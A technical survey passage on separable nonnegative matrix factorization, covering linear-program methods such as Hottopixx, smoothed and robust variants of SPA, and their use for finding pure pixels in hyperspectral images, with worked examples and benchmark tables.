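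## Linear programs and self-dictionary methods

SPA, XRAY and SNPA pick columns one at a time and never revise a pick. Self-dictionary methods treat all the data columns as a dictionary of candidate basis vectors and jointly select a few that reconstruct the others. Some of these methods have better noise bounds than SPA, but they take far more computation.

The bounds in this area use the l1 norm and assume that each column sums to one. We therefore divide every column in the running example by 4, which gives w1 = (1, 0, 0), w2 = (0.25, 0.75, 0) and w3 = (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The midpoint becomes (0.625, 0.375, 0) and the centre becomes (1/2, 1/3, 1/6).

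### One linear program per column

The first algorithm with a proof, by Arora and colleagues, tests each column separately, using a linear program to compute its l1 distance to the convex hull of the others. In the running example, the distance is 0.75 for w1 and w2, 0.67 for w3, and zero for the two mixtures, so the algorithm keeps the three pure columns.

This test fails if a basis vector has two pure columns, because each reproduces the other and the algorithm discards both. Noise causes further trouble, since it can push a mixture slightly outside the hull. The noisy version deals with both problems by using a number α, the smallest l1 distance from a basis vector to the convex hull of the other basis vectors. In the example, α is 1. Bittorf, Recht and colleagues (2012), in *Factoring nonnegative matrices with linear programs*, set out the steps:

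1. Compute the l1 distance between every pair of columns.
2. For each column, set aside all columns closer than 5ε/α + 2ε.
3. Compute the distance from the column to the hull of the remaining ones, and keep the column if the distance exceeds 2ε.
4. Group the kept columns that lie within 10ε/α + 6ε of each other, and take one column from each group.

A mixture far from every basis vector can't pass the third step, because all the noisy pure columns are available to reconstruct it. Averaging them with the right weights gives an error of at most 2ε, with up to ε from their noise and up to ε from the mixture's own. A mixture close to a basis vector may pass, but the fourth step then groups it with that vector's pure columns. If ε is below α²/(20 + 13α), each returned column lies within (10/α + 6)ε of its basis vector.

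The main practical difficulty is that the algorithm needs α as an input, but α depends on the basis vectors the algorithm is supposed to find. The algorithm is also hard to adapt to other kinds of noise because it uses the l1 norm.

### Hottopixx

Bittorf and colleagues replaced the n linear programs with a single one, called Hottopixx. Its variable is an n by n matrix C of nonnegative weights, where C(i,j) is the weight of column i in the reconstruction of column j, so the reconstructed data are XC. The user supplies the noise level ε, the number r and distinct objective coefficients p1, …, pn.

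```
minimise     p1 C(1,1) + p2 C(2,2) + ... + pn C(n,n)
subject to   every column of X - XC has l1 norm at most 2ε
             C(1,1) + C(2,2) + ... + C(n,n) = r
             C(i,j) ≤ C(i,i) ≤ 1     for all i and j
```

The diagonal entry C(i,i) is the weight of column i in its own reconstruction and the upper limit on its weight in the reconstruction of any other column. If this entry is zero, column i is not used in any reconstruction. The second constraint limits the sum of the diagonal entries to r, and solving the program determines how this weight is divided among the columns. The algorithm returns the r columns with the largest diagonal entries.

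For the running example without noise, the solution is

```
C = [ 1  0  0  0.5  1/3 ]
    [ 0  1  0  0.5  1/3 ]
    [ 0  0  1   0   1/3 ]
    [ 0  0  0   0    0  ]
    [ 0  0  0   0    0  ]
```

No other matrix satisfies the constraints. The columns of X sum to one, so the columns of C must as well, and every reconstruction is a weighted average. A vertex is not a weighted average of other points, so w1, w2 and w3 each need a diagonal entry of 1. These entries already add up to the required diagonal sum of 3, so the mixtures have diagonal entries of 0 and must be reconstructed from the pure columns. The first three rows of C are the matrix H.

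The costs matter when the data contain duplicates. Suppose a sixth column is an exact copy of w1. The two copies can share the weight in any proportion and still reproduce w1. If their costs are 0.2 and 0.7, an even split adds 0.45 to the objective and putting all the weight on the first copy adds 0.2, so the program selects the first copy alone. Any distinct costs make the program select a single copy, and random numbers are a convenient choice.

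With noisy data, the program allows an error of 2ε because even the correct weights can produce an error that large. They reproduce the noiseless data exactly, but the column being reconstructed contains noise of up to ε, and so does the weighted average of the pure columns.

### Near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are harmless without noise, but the first proof for noisy data excluded duplicates and near-duplicates. Bittorf and colleagues required every mixture to lie at least a distance g from every pure column, and the noise to be below min(αg, α²)/(9(r+1)). Gillis (2012), in *Robustness Analysis of Hottopixx, a Linear Programming Model for Factoring Nonnegative Matrices*, called the distance requirement very unnatural. In text, it would mean that each topic has exactly one anchor word.

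A sharper version of the argument by Gillis shows where the condition comes from. Let γ be the smallest l1 distance from a basis vector to the cone of the others. It is between α/2 and α, and is 0.5 in the running example. Let β be the largest weight that any mixture has on a single basis vector, which is 0.5 in the example because of the midpoint.

Now consider the pure column j of a basis vector wk. If C(j,j) is less than 1, other columns must supply the rest of the reconstruction, and at most a fraction β of what they supply is wk. The reconstruction therefore lacks at least (1−β)(1−C(j,j)) of wk. Other basis vectors have to fill this gap, which causes an error of at least γ per unit of missing weight. Since the program allows only a small error, C(j,j) must be close to 1. More precisely, if

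ε ≤ γ(1−β)/(9(r+1)),

every pure column has a diagonal entry above r/(r+1). All the mixtures together then have less than r/(r+1), because the total is r. The r largest entries therefore belong to the pure columns.

In this case the objective coefficients don't matter, because every C that satisfies the constraints gives the right answer. But if a pure column has a near-duplicate, β is close to 1 and the bound allows almost no noise, because the near-duplicate can take over part of the pure column's weight with hardly any error.

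Suppose the running example contained four noisy copies of w3, and the program assigned diagonal entries of 0.25 to each copy, 0.85 each to w1 and w2, and the remaining 0.3 to the midpoint. Hottopixx would select w1, w2 and the midpoint, which have the three largest entries, and miss w3. Gillis constructed data in which this kind of failure occurs when the noise exceeds γ/(r−1)². In that paper, Gillis left open whether Hottopixx tolerates any noise at all when near-duplicates are present.

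Grouping nearby columns before comparing weights fixes this. If r columns have diagonal entries above r/(r+1), Gillis's procedure returns them. Otherwise, for each column, it sums the diagonal entries of all columns within l1 distance 2ε. If the largest sum exceeds r/(r+1), it picks the corresponding column, removes that column's group and repeats. If this produces fewer than r groups, it doubles the distance and starts again. In the example, the four copies of w3 would have a combined weight of 1 and form a group.

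The clustered version works for any near-separable data if ε is below dγ/(99(r+1)), where d is the smallest l1 distance between two basis vectors. Each selected column is then within (49(r+1)/γ + 2)ε of its basis vector. Gillis compared the two versions on the difficult construction with 40 basis vectors, γ = 0.1 and three copies of each pure column. At a noise level of 0.046, plain Hottopixx found 35% of the basis vectors and the clustered version found 95%. That noise level is close to the limit for any algorithm, because noise of α/2, here 0.05, can move a basis vector into the hull of the others. The clustering took about 5% of the time needed to solve the linear program.

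Gillis also proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error much below ε/α if its only inputs are the data and the noise level. Suppose two mixtures lie on either side of w3, each about ε/α away, and noise moves w3 to the midpoint between them. These inputs are then not enough to distinguish whether the middle column is a noisy basis vector or a mixture of two other basis vectors. The method of Arora and colleagues attains this order of error, but it needs α as an input. The guarantee for the clustered version is worse by a factor of about r.

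### Leaving out the rank or the noise level

Fixing the total weight at r also causes a problem when the program can reconstruct the data with less, because it puts the surplus on the columns with the lowest objective coefficients. *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization* (Gillis and Luce, 2013) illustrates this with noiseless data consisting of the r unit vectors and their average. If the analyst enters a positive ε, each unit vector needs a diagonal entry of only 1 − 2ε. The surplus of 2rε can go to the average, which Hottopixx selects when 2rε exceeds 1 − 2ε. For ten basis vectors, this happens when ε is above about 0.045.

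Gillis and Luce removed the constraint on the total and made all costs positive, so the program now minimizes the weight it uses. The algorithm returns every column with a diagonal entry above 1/2. In the example with unit vectors, each unit vector gets a diagonal entry of 1 − 2ε and the average gets 0, so the algorithm returns the right columns for any ε below 0.25. The user no longer has to supply r, because it can be read from the number of large entries.

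If there are no near-duplicates, this program finds all the pure columns when ε is at most γ(1−β)/20. The limit rises to γ(1−β)/15 if the program allows a reconstruction error of ε instead of 2ε, which also worked much better in Gillis and Luce's experiments. Neither limit depends on r, unlike those for Hottopixx. For data with near-duplicates, Gillis and Luce could prove only the same bound as for the clustered version of Hottopixx, but they believed its dependence on r could be removed.

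They also adapted the program to data whose columns have different sums, because rescaling the columns to equal sums amplifies the noise in dark pixels. The adapted version limits the absolute error of each column instead of the relative error. It replaces C(i,j) ≤ C(i,i) with a constraint that accounts for the lengths of the two columns, since a bright column may need a weight above 1 on a darker one.

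An analyst who knows r but not ε can use Mizutani's 2022 version. It keeps the total weight at r and minimises the largest reconstruction error of any column, instead of minimising an objective subject to a fixed error. A clustering step then selects the columns. *Hyperspectral Image Data Reduction for Endmember Extraction* (Mizutani 2025, revised 2026) describes the method's guarantee as essentially equivalent to the one Gillis had proved.

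### Comparing the guarantees

The table compares the guarantees. The third column gives the value of each noise limit for the running example, where α = 1, γ = 0.5, β = 0.5, d = 1 and r = 3. For SPA, K is 1 and σ is 0.46 after the rescaling.

| Method | Noise must be below | In the example | Error of each pick | User supplies | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | α²/(20 + 13α) | 0.030 | (10/α + 6)ε | ε, α | n linear programs with about n variables each |
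| Hottopixx, no near-duplicates | γ(1−β)/(9(r+1)) | 0.0069 | ε | ε, r | at least order mn² |
| Hottopixx with clustering | dγ/(99(r+1)) | 0.0013 | (49(r+1)/γ + 2)ε | ε, r | at least order mn² |
| Gillis and Luce, no near-duplicates | γ(1−β)/15 | 0.017 | ε | ε | at least order mn² |
| Mizutani's 2022 version | order dγ/r | – | order rε/γ | r | at least order mn² |
| SPA | σ·min(1/(2√(r−1)), 1/4)/(1 + 80K²/σ²) | 0.0003 | (1 + 80K²/σ²)ε | r | about 2mnr |

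The SPA row gives noise in the l2 norm and the other rows give it in the l1 norm, which makes the linear programs look more tolerant of noise than they are. If noise is spread evenly over 200 spectral bands, its l1 norm is about 14 times its l2 norm, so an l1 limit of 0.0013 corresponds to an l2 limit of about 0.0001.

For well-conditioned data, the general guarantee for the linear programs is hardly better than SPA's. In the example, the error factor is 394 for Hottopixx with clustering and 384 for SPA. The linear programs have a clearer advantage when the basis vectors are nearly dependent. If γ and σ both shrink to a tenth while d and K stay the same, the error factor grows about tenfold for Hottopixx and a hundredfold for SPA. The permitted noise falls by a factor of ten for Hottopixx and about a thousand for SPA.

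Preconditioned SPA removes most of this advantage, because its error also grows only in proportion to K/σ. But unlike the linear programs, it still requires linearly independent basis vectors. In the earlier example with a fourth basis vector, w4 = (3, 0, 1), SPA could find only three of the four. After rescaling, γ is 0.125 for these four vectors, so the guarantee of Gillis and Luce holds for noise up to about 0.004.

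### Group-sparse models and greedy pursuit

If the data are separable, a matrix C with only r nonzero rows can reconstruct them. Minimising the number of nonzero rows directly is a hard combinatorial problem, so group-sparse models replace this number with a penalty that has one term per row. A typical model minimises

½‖X − XC‖² + λ · (sum over all rows of C of the row's largest entry),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, the weights in C are nonnegative, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and the number of columns used. Other models use a different measure of each row's size. The penalty makes it cheap to use a column again once it has a large weight somewhere, and expensive to bring in a new one.

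Hottopixx is closely related to this model because its constraint C(i,j) ≤ C(i,i) makes each diagonal entry the largest in its row, so the trace of C equals the sum of the row maxima. Hottopixx fixes this sum, while Gillis and Luce's program minimises a weighted version of it.

Two group-sparse methods were published in 2012, one by Esser and colleagues and one by Elhamifar and colleagues. According to Bittorf and colleagues, Esser's group proved recovery only in the limit of vanishing noise, for a restricted noise model and after removing duplicates and near-duplicates. Elhamifar's group proved it for noiseless data without duplicate pure columns. Duplicates are a problem because the penalty does not force the solution to choose one copy. If two copies of w1 share the weight equally, their row maxima are 0.5 and 0.5. If one copy carries all the weight, they are 1 and 0. Both solutions have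 the same penalty, and there are no distinct objective coefficients to break the tie. Esser and colleagues therefore first reduced the data with k-means clustering.

A greedy alternative to these convex models starts with no columns and repeatedly adds the one that correlates best with the part of the data still unexplained. Fu and Ma found that this method is related to the search for pure pixels. For one scoring rule, it is identical to SPA. Let P be the matrix that projects out the columns chosen so far, and let ri = Pxi be the residual of column i. The score of each column xj is its largest absolute inner product with any residual. Because P is an orthogonal projection, the inner product of xj with ri equals that of rj with ri, which is at most the product of their lengths. The highest score is therefore the squared length of the longest residual. The column with that residual attains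 this score, so the greedy method adds it, as SPA does.

By contrast, a rule that sums the scores over all residuals favours columns that explain a little of each residual, as greedy XRAY did when it picked the midpoint first in the running example.

### Solving a program with n² variables

The linear programs have n² weights, the entries of C, plus about mn variables that express the l1 norm in linear form. In Gillis and Luce's tests, a commercial solver took about a minute for a 100 by 100 matrix on a two-core computer with 2 GB of memory. For an image with a million pixels, C would have a trillion entries.

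Bittorf and colleagues used a first-order method instead of a general-purpose solver. It improves C in many small steps and never solves a system of equations. Each step picks one measurement (a row of X) at random and changes the weights to reduce the reconstruction errors in that row. It then restores the constraints on individual entries, though in practice only occasionally. After each pass through the rows, the method adjusts a penalty that pushes the sum of C's diagonal towards r. A step changes few entries if the row is sparse, and different processors can work on different parts of C. The table gives the times for finding 100 columns on a machine with 12 cores and 128 GB of memory.

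| Data | Columns (n) | Measurements (m) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,600 | 64,000 | 338 s |
| People and places on web pages | 44,739 | 351,849 | 478 s |
| Reuters news | 47,153 | 781,265 | 430 s |

For the Reuters data, C has 2.2 billion entries, and the program stores all of them. A classifier that used 1,500 selected words had an error rate of 7%, compared with 5.5% for one that used all 47,153 words.

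Stopping a first-order method early gives an approximate solution, which the noise theorems do not cover. In over 2,000 small synthetic experiments, an exact solver usually had the lowest reconstruction error but was much too slow for larger matrices. The first-order method took far less time than the algorithm of Arora and colleagues and handled noise better. Even four passes of the first-order method gave a lower error than that algorithm when the noise was far above the level its guarantee allows.

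The Frank–Wolfe method reduces the memory needed. MERIT, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2022, applies it to a group-sparse model. Each step minimises a linear approximation of the objective at the current C. If each column of C must be nonnegative and sum to one, this approximation has a minimum where each column has all its weight on a single entry. The step therefore moves each column of C part of the way towards putting all its weight on one data column, which adds at most one nonzero entry to that column of C. After 50 steps, an image with 94,249 pixels needs fewer than five million stored weights instead of nearly nine billion.

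Column generation also avoids solving the full program at once. It solves the linear program for a small subset of the data, adds what is missing, and repeats until the solution is optimal for the whole program. Mizutani used it to solve the 2022 version exactly in eight hours for Urban, an aerial image of this size.

### Removing mixtures first

The latest of these approaches, by Mizutani, shrinks the data before solving any large problem. It first reduces the image to r dimensions with a truncated SVD, then goes through the columns one by one and discards each column that is a nonnegative combination of the other remaining columns. Each check is a nonnegative least-squares problem, so it resembles the test of Arora and colleagues, but it uses the cone instead of the convex hull. Because the method discards columns as it goes, exact duplicates do not eliminate each other.

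Noise can make a mixture an extreme ray or hide a pure column inside the cone, so the remaining columns are only candidates. Let s be the smallest l1 norm of Wz over all vectors z with l1 norm one. Mizutani proved that if ε is below s/9, the remaining columns include a different column within (9/s + 1)ε of each basis vector. This bound has no factor of r, so the remaining columns contain better estimates than the linear program is guaranteed to find.

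The reduction kept 53 of 10,000 pixels in an image of Jasper Ridge, 20 of 9,025 in the Samson image, and 483 in the Urban image. Reducing the whole Urban image at once took 22 minutes. Splitting its pixels into 30 clusters, reducing each cluster, and then reducing the combined result took two minutes.

However, running the linear program on only the remaining pixels gave poor results. Mizutani measured the error as the angle between the estimated and reference spectra after subtracting their means, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average error rose from 6.8 for the full program to 12.2 on Jasper Ridge, and from 7.9 to 15.9 on Urban. The reduced data contained good candidates, with average errors of about 6 in both images, but the method failed to select them. Its clustering step works better when several similar pixels surround each basis vector, and the reduction had removed most of those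 pixels.

Mizutani therefore put some randomly chosen pixels back, ran the linear program, repeated this five times with different random pixels and averaged the results. A total of 100 pixels per run was enough for Jasper Ridge and Samson, while Urban needed 10,000. This cut the computation from 272 seconds to 8 for Jasper Ridge and from eight hours to 17 minutes for Urban, with about the same errors as the full program.

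| Method | Jasper Ridge | Samson | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 21.3 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| SPA with ellipsoid preprocessing | 17.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| SNPA | 22.2 | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| MERIT, best of ten values of λ | 10.7 | 22.6 | 19.5 |
| Linear program on reduced data | 7.1 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

Random pixels alone could not replace the reduction on Urban, where 10,000 of them gave an error of 14.5. On Samson they did better than the combination, with an error of 2.0. For each of Samson's three materials, at least a tenth of the pixels are a close match, so a random sample contains good examples of all three. Few pixels in Urban resemble either of the two roof materials, so a random sample may miss them.

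### When the extra computation is worthwhile

The best evidence for the linear programs comes from Jasper Ridge and Urban, two real images on which they more than halved the error of SPA. On Samson, however, the ellipsoid version of SPA was slightly more accurate, and it takes much less computation. The Urban result also depended on a filter that first removed 2,995 pixels; without it, the error was 12.1 instead of 8.0.

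For a few thousand columns, the linear program takes minutes at most, so it is worth trying, especially if the basis vectors are similar or some materials are rare. For a large image, SPA with preconditioning is the natural first choice. The linear program becomes attractive if different preconditioners lead to conflicting results, or if r exceeds the rank of the data, which rules out SPA.

The reduction that makes large images manageable depends on their low dimension. The three images have three to six dimensions after the SVD, and more than 99% of their pixels lie inside the cone generated by the rest. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, noise turns a much larger share of the columns into extreme rays, so the reduction may remove few of them. Neural network activations also have hundreds of dimensions, and a collection of them can easily contain millions of columns.

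## Averaging near-pure columns and handling outliers

SPA and the linear programs return individual data columns, so their estimates contain all the noise in those columns. This wastes information when a basis vector has many pure columns. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation s in each of 200 bands, a single grass pixel is typically 14s from the true spectrum, but the average of 10,000 such pixels is only about 0.14s from it.

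Adding data can weaken the guarantees, because the noise level ε is a maximum over all columns. With two measurements per column, the noise in one column is longer than ts with probability e^(−t²/2). Among n columns, the expected number with noise above that length is n·e^(−t²/2), which falls to one at t = √(2 ln n). The largest noise is therefore about 3.7s among a thousand columns and 5.3s among a million, and it grows without limit as n increases.

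Jin and colleagues worked out the general case. For large n, the greatest squared length of a noise vector is close to 2s² ln n if the number of measurements m is much smaller than ln n, and close to ms² if m is much larger. With 200 bands, the longest noise vector has length about 16s among a thousand pixels and 18s among a million, so here the dimension matters more than the number of pixels. SPA is also biased towards columns that noise has pushed outwards, so its picks tend to lie outside the true simplex.

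A single corrupted column can do more damage than ordinary noise. Suppose we add to the running example a fourth measurement that is zero in all five columns, and then a sixth column, (0, 0, 0, 5), from a faulty detector. SPA picks the faulty column first because its length is 5, which is greater than w1's length of 4. It then picks w1 and w2 and, because r = 3, stops before finding w3.

### Subset smoothing

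In *Finding a latent k-simplex in O∗(k · nnz(data)) time via Subset Smoothing*, Bhattacharyya and Kannan (2019) replace single columns with averages of q columns. They assume that, without noise, at least q columns would lie close to each basis vector. Let δ = q/n be the corresponding fraction of the data.

They measure noise by ν, the largest singular value of N divided by √n. This is the root-mean-square noise over all columns, in the direction where it is greatest. When the noise is independent and Gaussian and there are many more columns than measurements, ν is close to s, and a few very noisy columns hardly change it.

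The noise in the average of any q columns has length at most ν/√δ. This average noise is Nz/q, where z has a one for each chosen column and zeros elsewhere. Since z has length √q, Nz/q has length at most ν√n·√q/q = ν/√δ. If δ is 1%, the bound is about 10s however large n is. It is much greater than 0.14s because it also covers sets of columns chosen for their noise.

There are far too many sets of q columns to list, but finding the average that lies furthest in a given direction only requires sorting. The algorithm repeats three steps r times:

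1. Choose a random direction in the r-dimensional subspace that best fits the data, perpendicular to the averages already found.
2. Compute the inner product of every column with this direction.
3. Average the q columns with the highest values, or the q with the lowest if their average lies further from zero.

The guarantee also requires the component of each basis vector perpendicular to all the others to be at least θ times as long as the longest basis vector. If ν/√δ is at most θ³/(4500r⁹) times the length of the shortest basis vector, then with probability at least 1 − c/√r, for some constant c, every average is within (150r⁴/θ)·ν/√δ of its basis vector.

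These constants are too large for practical use. For ten perpendicular basis vectors of length 1, the limit on ν/√δ is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The theorem matters because neither the limit nor the error factor depends on n or m. Bhattacharyya and Kannan also give a reason to think that ν/√δ is the right scale: even for r = 2, an algorithm with an error of smaller order could find hidden cliques (fully connected groups of nodes) too small for any polynomial-time algorithm known at the time. They ran no experiments.

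### Smoothed VCA and smoothed SPA

Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo turned this idea into two practical algorithms in *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). Smoothed VCA follows the three steps above but can take the median of each measurement instead of the mean. If a basis vector has 100 pure columns and q is 150, the mean includes 50 mixtures, while the median still falls among the pure columns or close to them. The median starts to fail when q reaches about twice the number of pure columns.

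Smoothed SPA replaces the random direction with the residual of the longest column. It takes the q columns furthest in that direction, averages them, projects out the result and repeats. With q = 1, it is ordinary SPA. Bhattacharyya and Kannan's theorem extends to smoothed VCA, but smoothed SPA has no guarantee for q above 1.

The table gives the reconstruction errors, in percent, on three hyperspectral images with 94,249 to 160,000 pixels. For smoothed VCA, the errors are medians of 30 runs.

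| Columns averaged (q) | Smoothed VCA: San Diego | Urban | Terrain | Smoothed SPA: San Diego | Urban | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.42 | 9.13 | 5.11 | 5.90 | 9.46 | 5.01 |
| 100 | 4.92 | 6.10 | 4.04 | 9.29 | 6.65 | 4.03 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 6.77 | 3.92 | 5.82 | 6.22 | 8.05 |
| 2,000 | 4.40 | 6.36 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 6.11 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 4.66 | 6.94 | 4.19 | 4.65 | 5.91 | 5.38 |

Averaging helped smoothed VCA at every setting, but smoothed SPA became much worse at some settings. Nadisic and colleagues attribute this to small groups of very long columns. This can happen as in the example above, where the faulty column sets the direction and all other columns have an inner product of zero with that direction, so the rest of the group is arbitrary.

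Nadisic and colleagues also compared their methods with subset smoothing, which did worse than smoothed VCA on all three images. They attribute this mainly to the way it selects the columns with the q largest absolute inner products, which can mix columns from opposite ends of the data. The algorithm that Bhattacharyya and Kannan published avoids this problem by maximising the absolute value of the average, so the comparison understates how well subset smoothing can work.

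The best q varies with the data, and Nadisic and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose it. On face images with 361 pixels, where the pixels are the columns, the error of smoothed SPA fell from 20.8% to 19.6% at q = 10 but returned to 20.8% at q = 20. On images with 10,304 pixels, averaging 200 still helped. A single q for all basis vectors also works poorly when some are rare. If q is 100 and a material has ten pure pixels, the other 90 pixels in its group are mixtures.

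### Pseudo-points

Jin and colleagues' pseudo-point SPA (pp-SPA) averages neighbouring points before running SPA. It first projects the data onto the (r−1)-dimensional flat surface that fits them best, then draws a ball of radius Δ around each projected point. If the ball contains fewer than N points, pp-SPA deletes the point at the centre. Otherwise, it replaces that point with the average of all points in the ball. SPA then runs on the averages. Jin and colleagues use N = 3 and set Δ to a fifth of the greatest distance between a projected point and the mean.

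The last step cannot work as written because it uses SPA to find r vertices in r − 1 dimensions, where SPA can return at most r − 1. Appending the same constant to every point, as TL-SPA does, solves this.

The analysis assumes Gaussian noise, a small r and many pure columns for each basis vector. The projection reduces the worst noise from about s√m to s√(2 ln n) when m is large. If a fixed fraction of the columns is pure for each basis vector and m is small enough relative to n, averaging reduces it further, to the order of s√(ln ln n). For 200 bands and a million pixels, these are about 14s, 5.3s and 1.6s, ignoring constants. The final error bound multiplies the remaining noise by a factor taken from the disputed improvement to SPA's bound, so the guarantee for the vertices is less certain than the noise reduction.

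Jin and colleagues simulated a triangle with ten pure points at each corner and the rest spread evenly inside. They used 1,000 points and s = 1, varied m from 1 to 50, and took the mean error over 20 repetitions. Projection and averaging each improved on SPA, and combining them worked best. Averaging without projection helped less in high dimensions, where noise moves even two copies of the same point far apart.

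Averaging also pulls corners inwards, because a ball around a corner contains points from inside the simplex. If the points near a right-angled corner are evenly spread, their average lies about 0.6Δ from the corner. On data with little noise, pp-SPA can therefore be less accurate than SPA.

### A convex model that keeps every copy

All these methods need a group size or a radius in advance. Pan and colleagues avoid specifying the size of each group by changing the objective of the linear program. They call data smooth separable when each basis vector has a group of pure columns, and the groups may differ in size. Their program keeps Gillis and Luce's constraints but minimises the sum of the squared diagonal entries of C instead of the sum of the diagonal entries.

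Squaring the diagonal entries makes the solution spread the weight evenly over all copies of a column, whereas Hottopixx selects one. If w1 has two copies, diagonal entries of 1 and 0 add 1 to the objective, while entries of 0.5 and 0.5 add only 0.5. If three basis vectors have two, three and one pure columns, the diagonal entries for those columns are 1/2, 1/3 and 1 respectively, and the entries for the mixtures are zero. The algorithm then groups the columns with large weights and averages each group.

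If every group has p columns, and γ and β are defined as for the linear programs, the theorem guarantees that all pure columns are identified when the l1 noise level is below γ(1−β)/(18pr). Each estimate is then within ε of its basis vector. The condition is stricter for larger groups. In the running example with 100 copies of each basis vector, the limit is about 0.00005, compared with 0.017 for Gillis and Luce's program without near-duplicates. Pan and colleagues explain that finding every copy is harder than finding one, and that averaging cannot help if the noise is the same in all copies. If the noise is independent and Gaussian, averaging 100 correctly identified copies reduces the expected error tenfold.

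In practice, the implementation solves a penalised version of the program, and the user supplies r and the total number of columns to keep. On real images, the error in the basis vectors is measured as the size of the error in W divided by the size of W, after the columns are rescaled.

| Image | Method | Reconstruction error | Error in the basis vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper Ridge | SPA | 8.7% | 48.5% |
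| | Smoothed SPA | 6.6% | 26.7% |
| | Convex model | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Urban | SPA | 10.3% | 66.8% |
| | Smoothed SPA | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| | Convex model | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Samson | SPA | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| | Smoothed SPA | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| | Convex model | 4.1% | 2.6% |

The convex model took 10 to 30 minutes per image, and the other two took a few seconds. For Urban, the convex model used only one pixel in nine to estimate W. The gap on Urban also depends on how the image is prepared. Nadisic and colleagues reached a reconstruction error of 5.9% on this image with smoothed SPA, after setting 68 extreme pixels to zero. They caution that the reference spectra for such images come from numerical methods and may be wrong.

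### Removing outliers after the selection

To handle outliers, the analyst can use SPA to extract more than r columns, compute the weights H and keep the r columns that other data points use most. Gillis credits this remedy to his earlier work with Vavasis. In the example with the faulty detector, four rounds of SPA return the faulty column along with w1, w2 and w3. The midpoint uses w1 and w2, and the centre uses all three basis vectors. No other column uses the faulty one, so the analyst discards it.

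This fails if a true basis vector occurs only in its own pure column. Without the centre, no other column would use w3, so the weights would not distinguish w3 from the faulty column. The method also needs the outliers and basis vectors together to be linearly independent, so it cannot handle 200 different outliers in an image with 158 bands. Several pixels with the same fault can reconstruct one another and look like a material.

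For the convex model, Pan and colleagues proved that taking the median of each group also tolerates outliers, as long as there are fewer of them than pure columns in the smallest group. They tested this on data with five basis vectors, ten copies of each and no mixtures. With up to nine outliers, the median recovered the basis vectors exactly, while the error of the mean grew with every outlier added.

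### Choosing columns by the remaining error

Robust SPA, which Gillis proposed in 2019, compares several candidate columns in each round and picks the one that leaves the smallest residual. The first candidate is the longest column. The algorithm then shrinks the data along that direction until another column is twice as long as the first candidate, takes the longest column as the next candidate, and repeats until it has d candidates. To measure the residual each candidate leaves, it projects that candidate out of the unshrunken residual and adds up the lengths of the resulting columns. Adding up squared lengths worked poorly, because a few outliers then dominate the sum.

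Without noise, a mixture cannot become a candidate, because each candidate maximises a strictly convex function. Robust SPA therefore avoids greedy XRAY's mistake of picking the midpoint.

Gillis tested robust SPA on matrices with ten basis vectors, 1,000 data points and ten outliers that were longer than the basis vectors on average. Standard SPA did very poorly. Robust SPA found more than 99% of the pure columns with at least 40 candidates and 25 measurements, but it could not reliably avoid the outliers with 20 candidates or fewer. If there are more outliers than candidates, all the candidates may be outliers.

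The next table gives reconstruction errors in percent. The last column comes from Nadisic and colleagues, who set the most extreme pixels to zero and then ran ordinary SPA.

| Image | SPA | Robust SPA, d = 10 | Robust SPA, d = 20 | SPA without extreme pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 12.62 | 6.63 | 6.03 | 5.90 |
| Urban | 9.58 | 7.65 | 6.66 | 9.46 |
| Cuprite | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.83 | – |

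In the San Diego image, five of SPA's eight picks were outliers, compared with two for robust SPA with ten candidates and none with 20. Removing 19 of the 160,000 pixels was about as effective, though part of the improvement may be because those pixels no longer count towards the error. Removal also avoids most of the computation, since robust SPA with 20 candidates took 124 seconds and SPA took three. The Cuprite image has no outliers, so there was nothing to gain from handling them.

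Urban is different because its outliers are real materials that cover little of the image. Removing extreme pixels hardly changed the error. Robust SPA lowered the error by favouring common materials, which is a disadvantage if the analyst is looking for a rare one.

The example with the faulty detector has the same problem. Robust SPA correctly picks w1 first, which leaves residuals with a total length of 13.2, whereas picking the faulty column would leave 15.0. It then picks w2, which leaves 7.7 instead of 8.2. In the third round, picking w3 would leave the faulty column, with length 5, but picking the faulty column leaves only 2.7, so robust SPA misses w3, which only two columns contain.

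Deleting isolated points, as pp-SPA does, can also remove a rare basis vector. If a material occurs in one pixel and in no mixture, that pixel and a corrupted one can have identical values, so no algorithm can use X alone to tell them apart. The analyst needs other information, such as a second image of the same place.

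## Pure pixels in hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral camera records the light from each patch of ground in a hundred or more narrow wavelength bands, producing one image per band. Each pixel's measurements form one column of a matrix, so an image of 307 by 307 pixels with 162 usable bands becomes a 162 by 94,249 matrix.

### The linear mixing model

In the linear mixing model, a pixel's spectrum is the average of its materials' spectra, weighted by the share of the area each covers, plus noise. This is X = WH + N with the condition that the weights in each column of H, called abundances, sum to one. According to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues, 2012), for the model to be accurate, the materials must lie side by side in separate patches, like the squares of a checkerboard, and light must strike only one of them on its way to the camera. The mixing then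 happens inside the instrument, because its resolution is too coarse to separate the patches.

Under these conditions, a pixel is pure if it fits entirely inside one patch. A square roof with 10-metre sides parallel to the pixel grid contains an average of 16 whole pixels when pixels are 2 metres wide, one when they are 5 metres wide, and none when they are at least 10 metres wide.

What counts as one material depends on the purpose of the analysis. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues give the example of a brick pavement with mortar between the bricks. An analyst who doesn't need to measure the mortar can treat brick and mortar as one endmember, and a pixel containing both is then pure.

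### Three classic searches

Boardman, Kruse and Green introduced the pixel purity index (PPI) in 1995. The method first reduces the noise and the dimension of the data. It then projects the pixels onto random directions, called skewers, and counts how often each pixel lies at either end. The pixels with the highest counts are the candidate pure pixels. Several of them may show the same material, so someone still has to group them.

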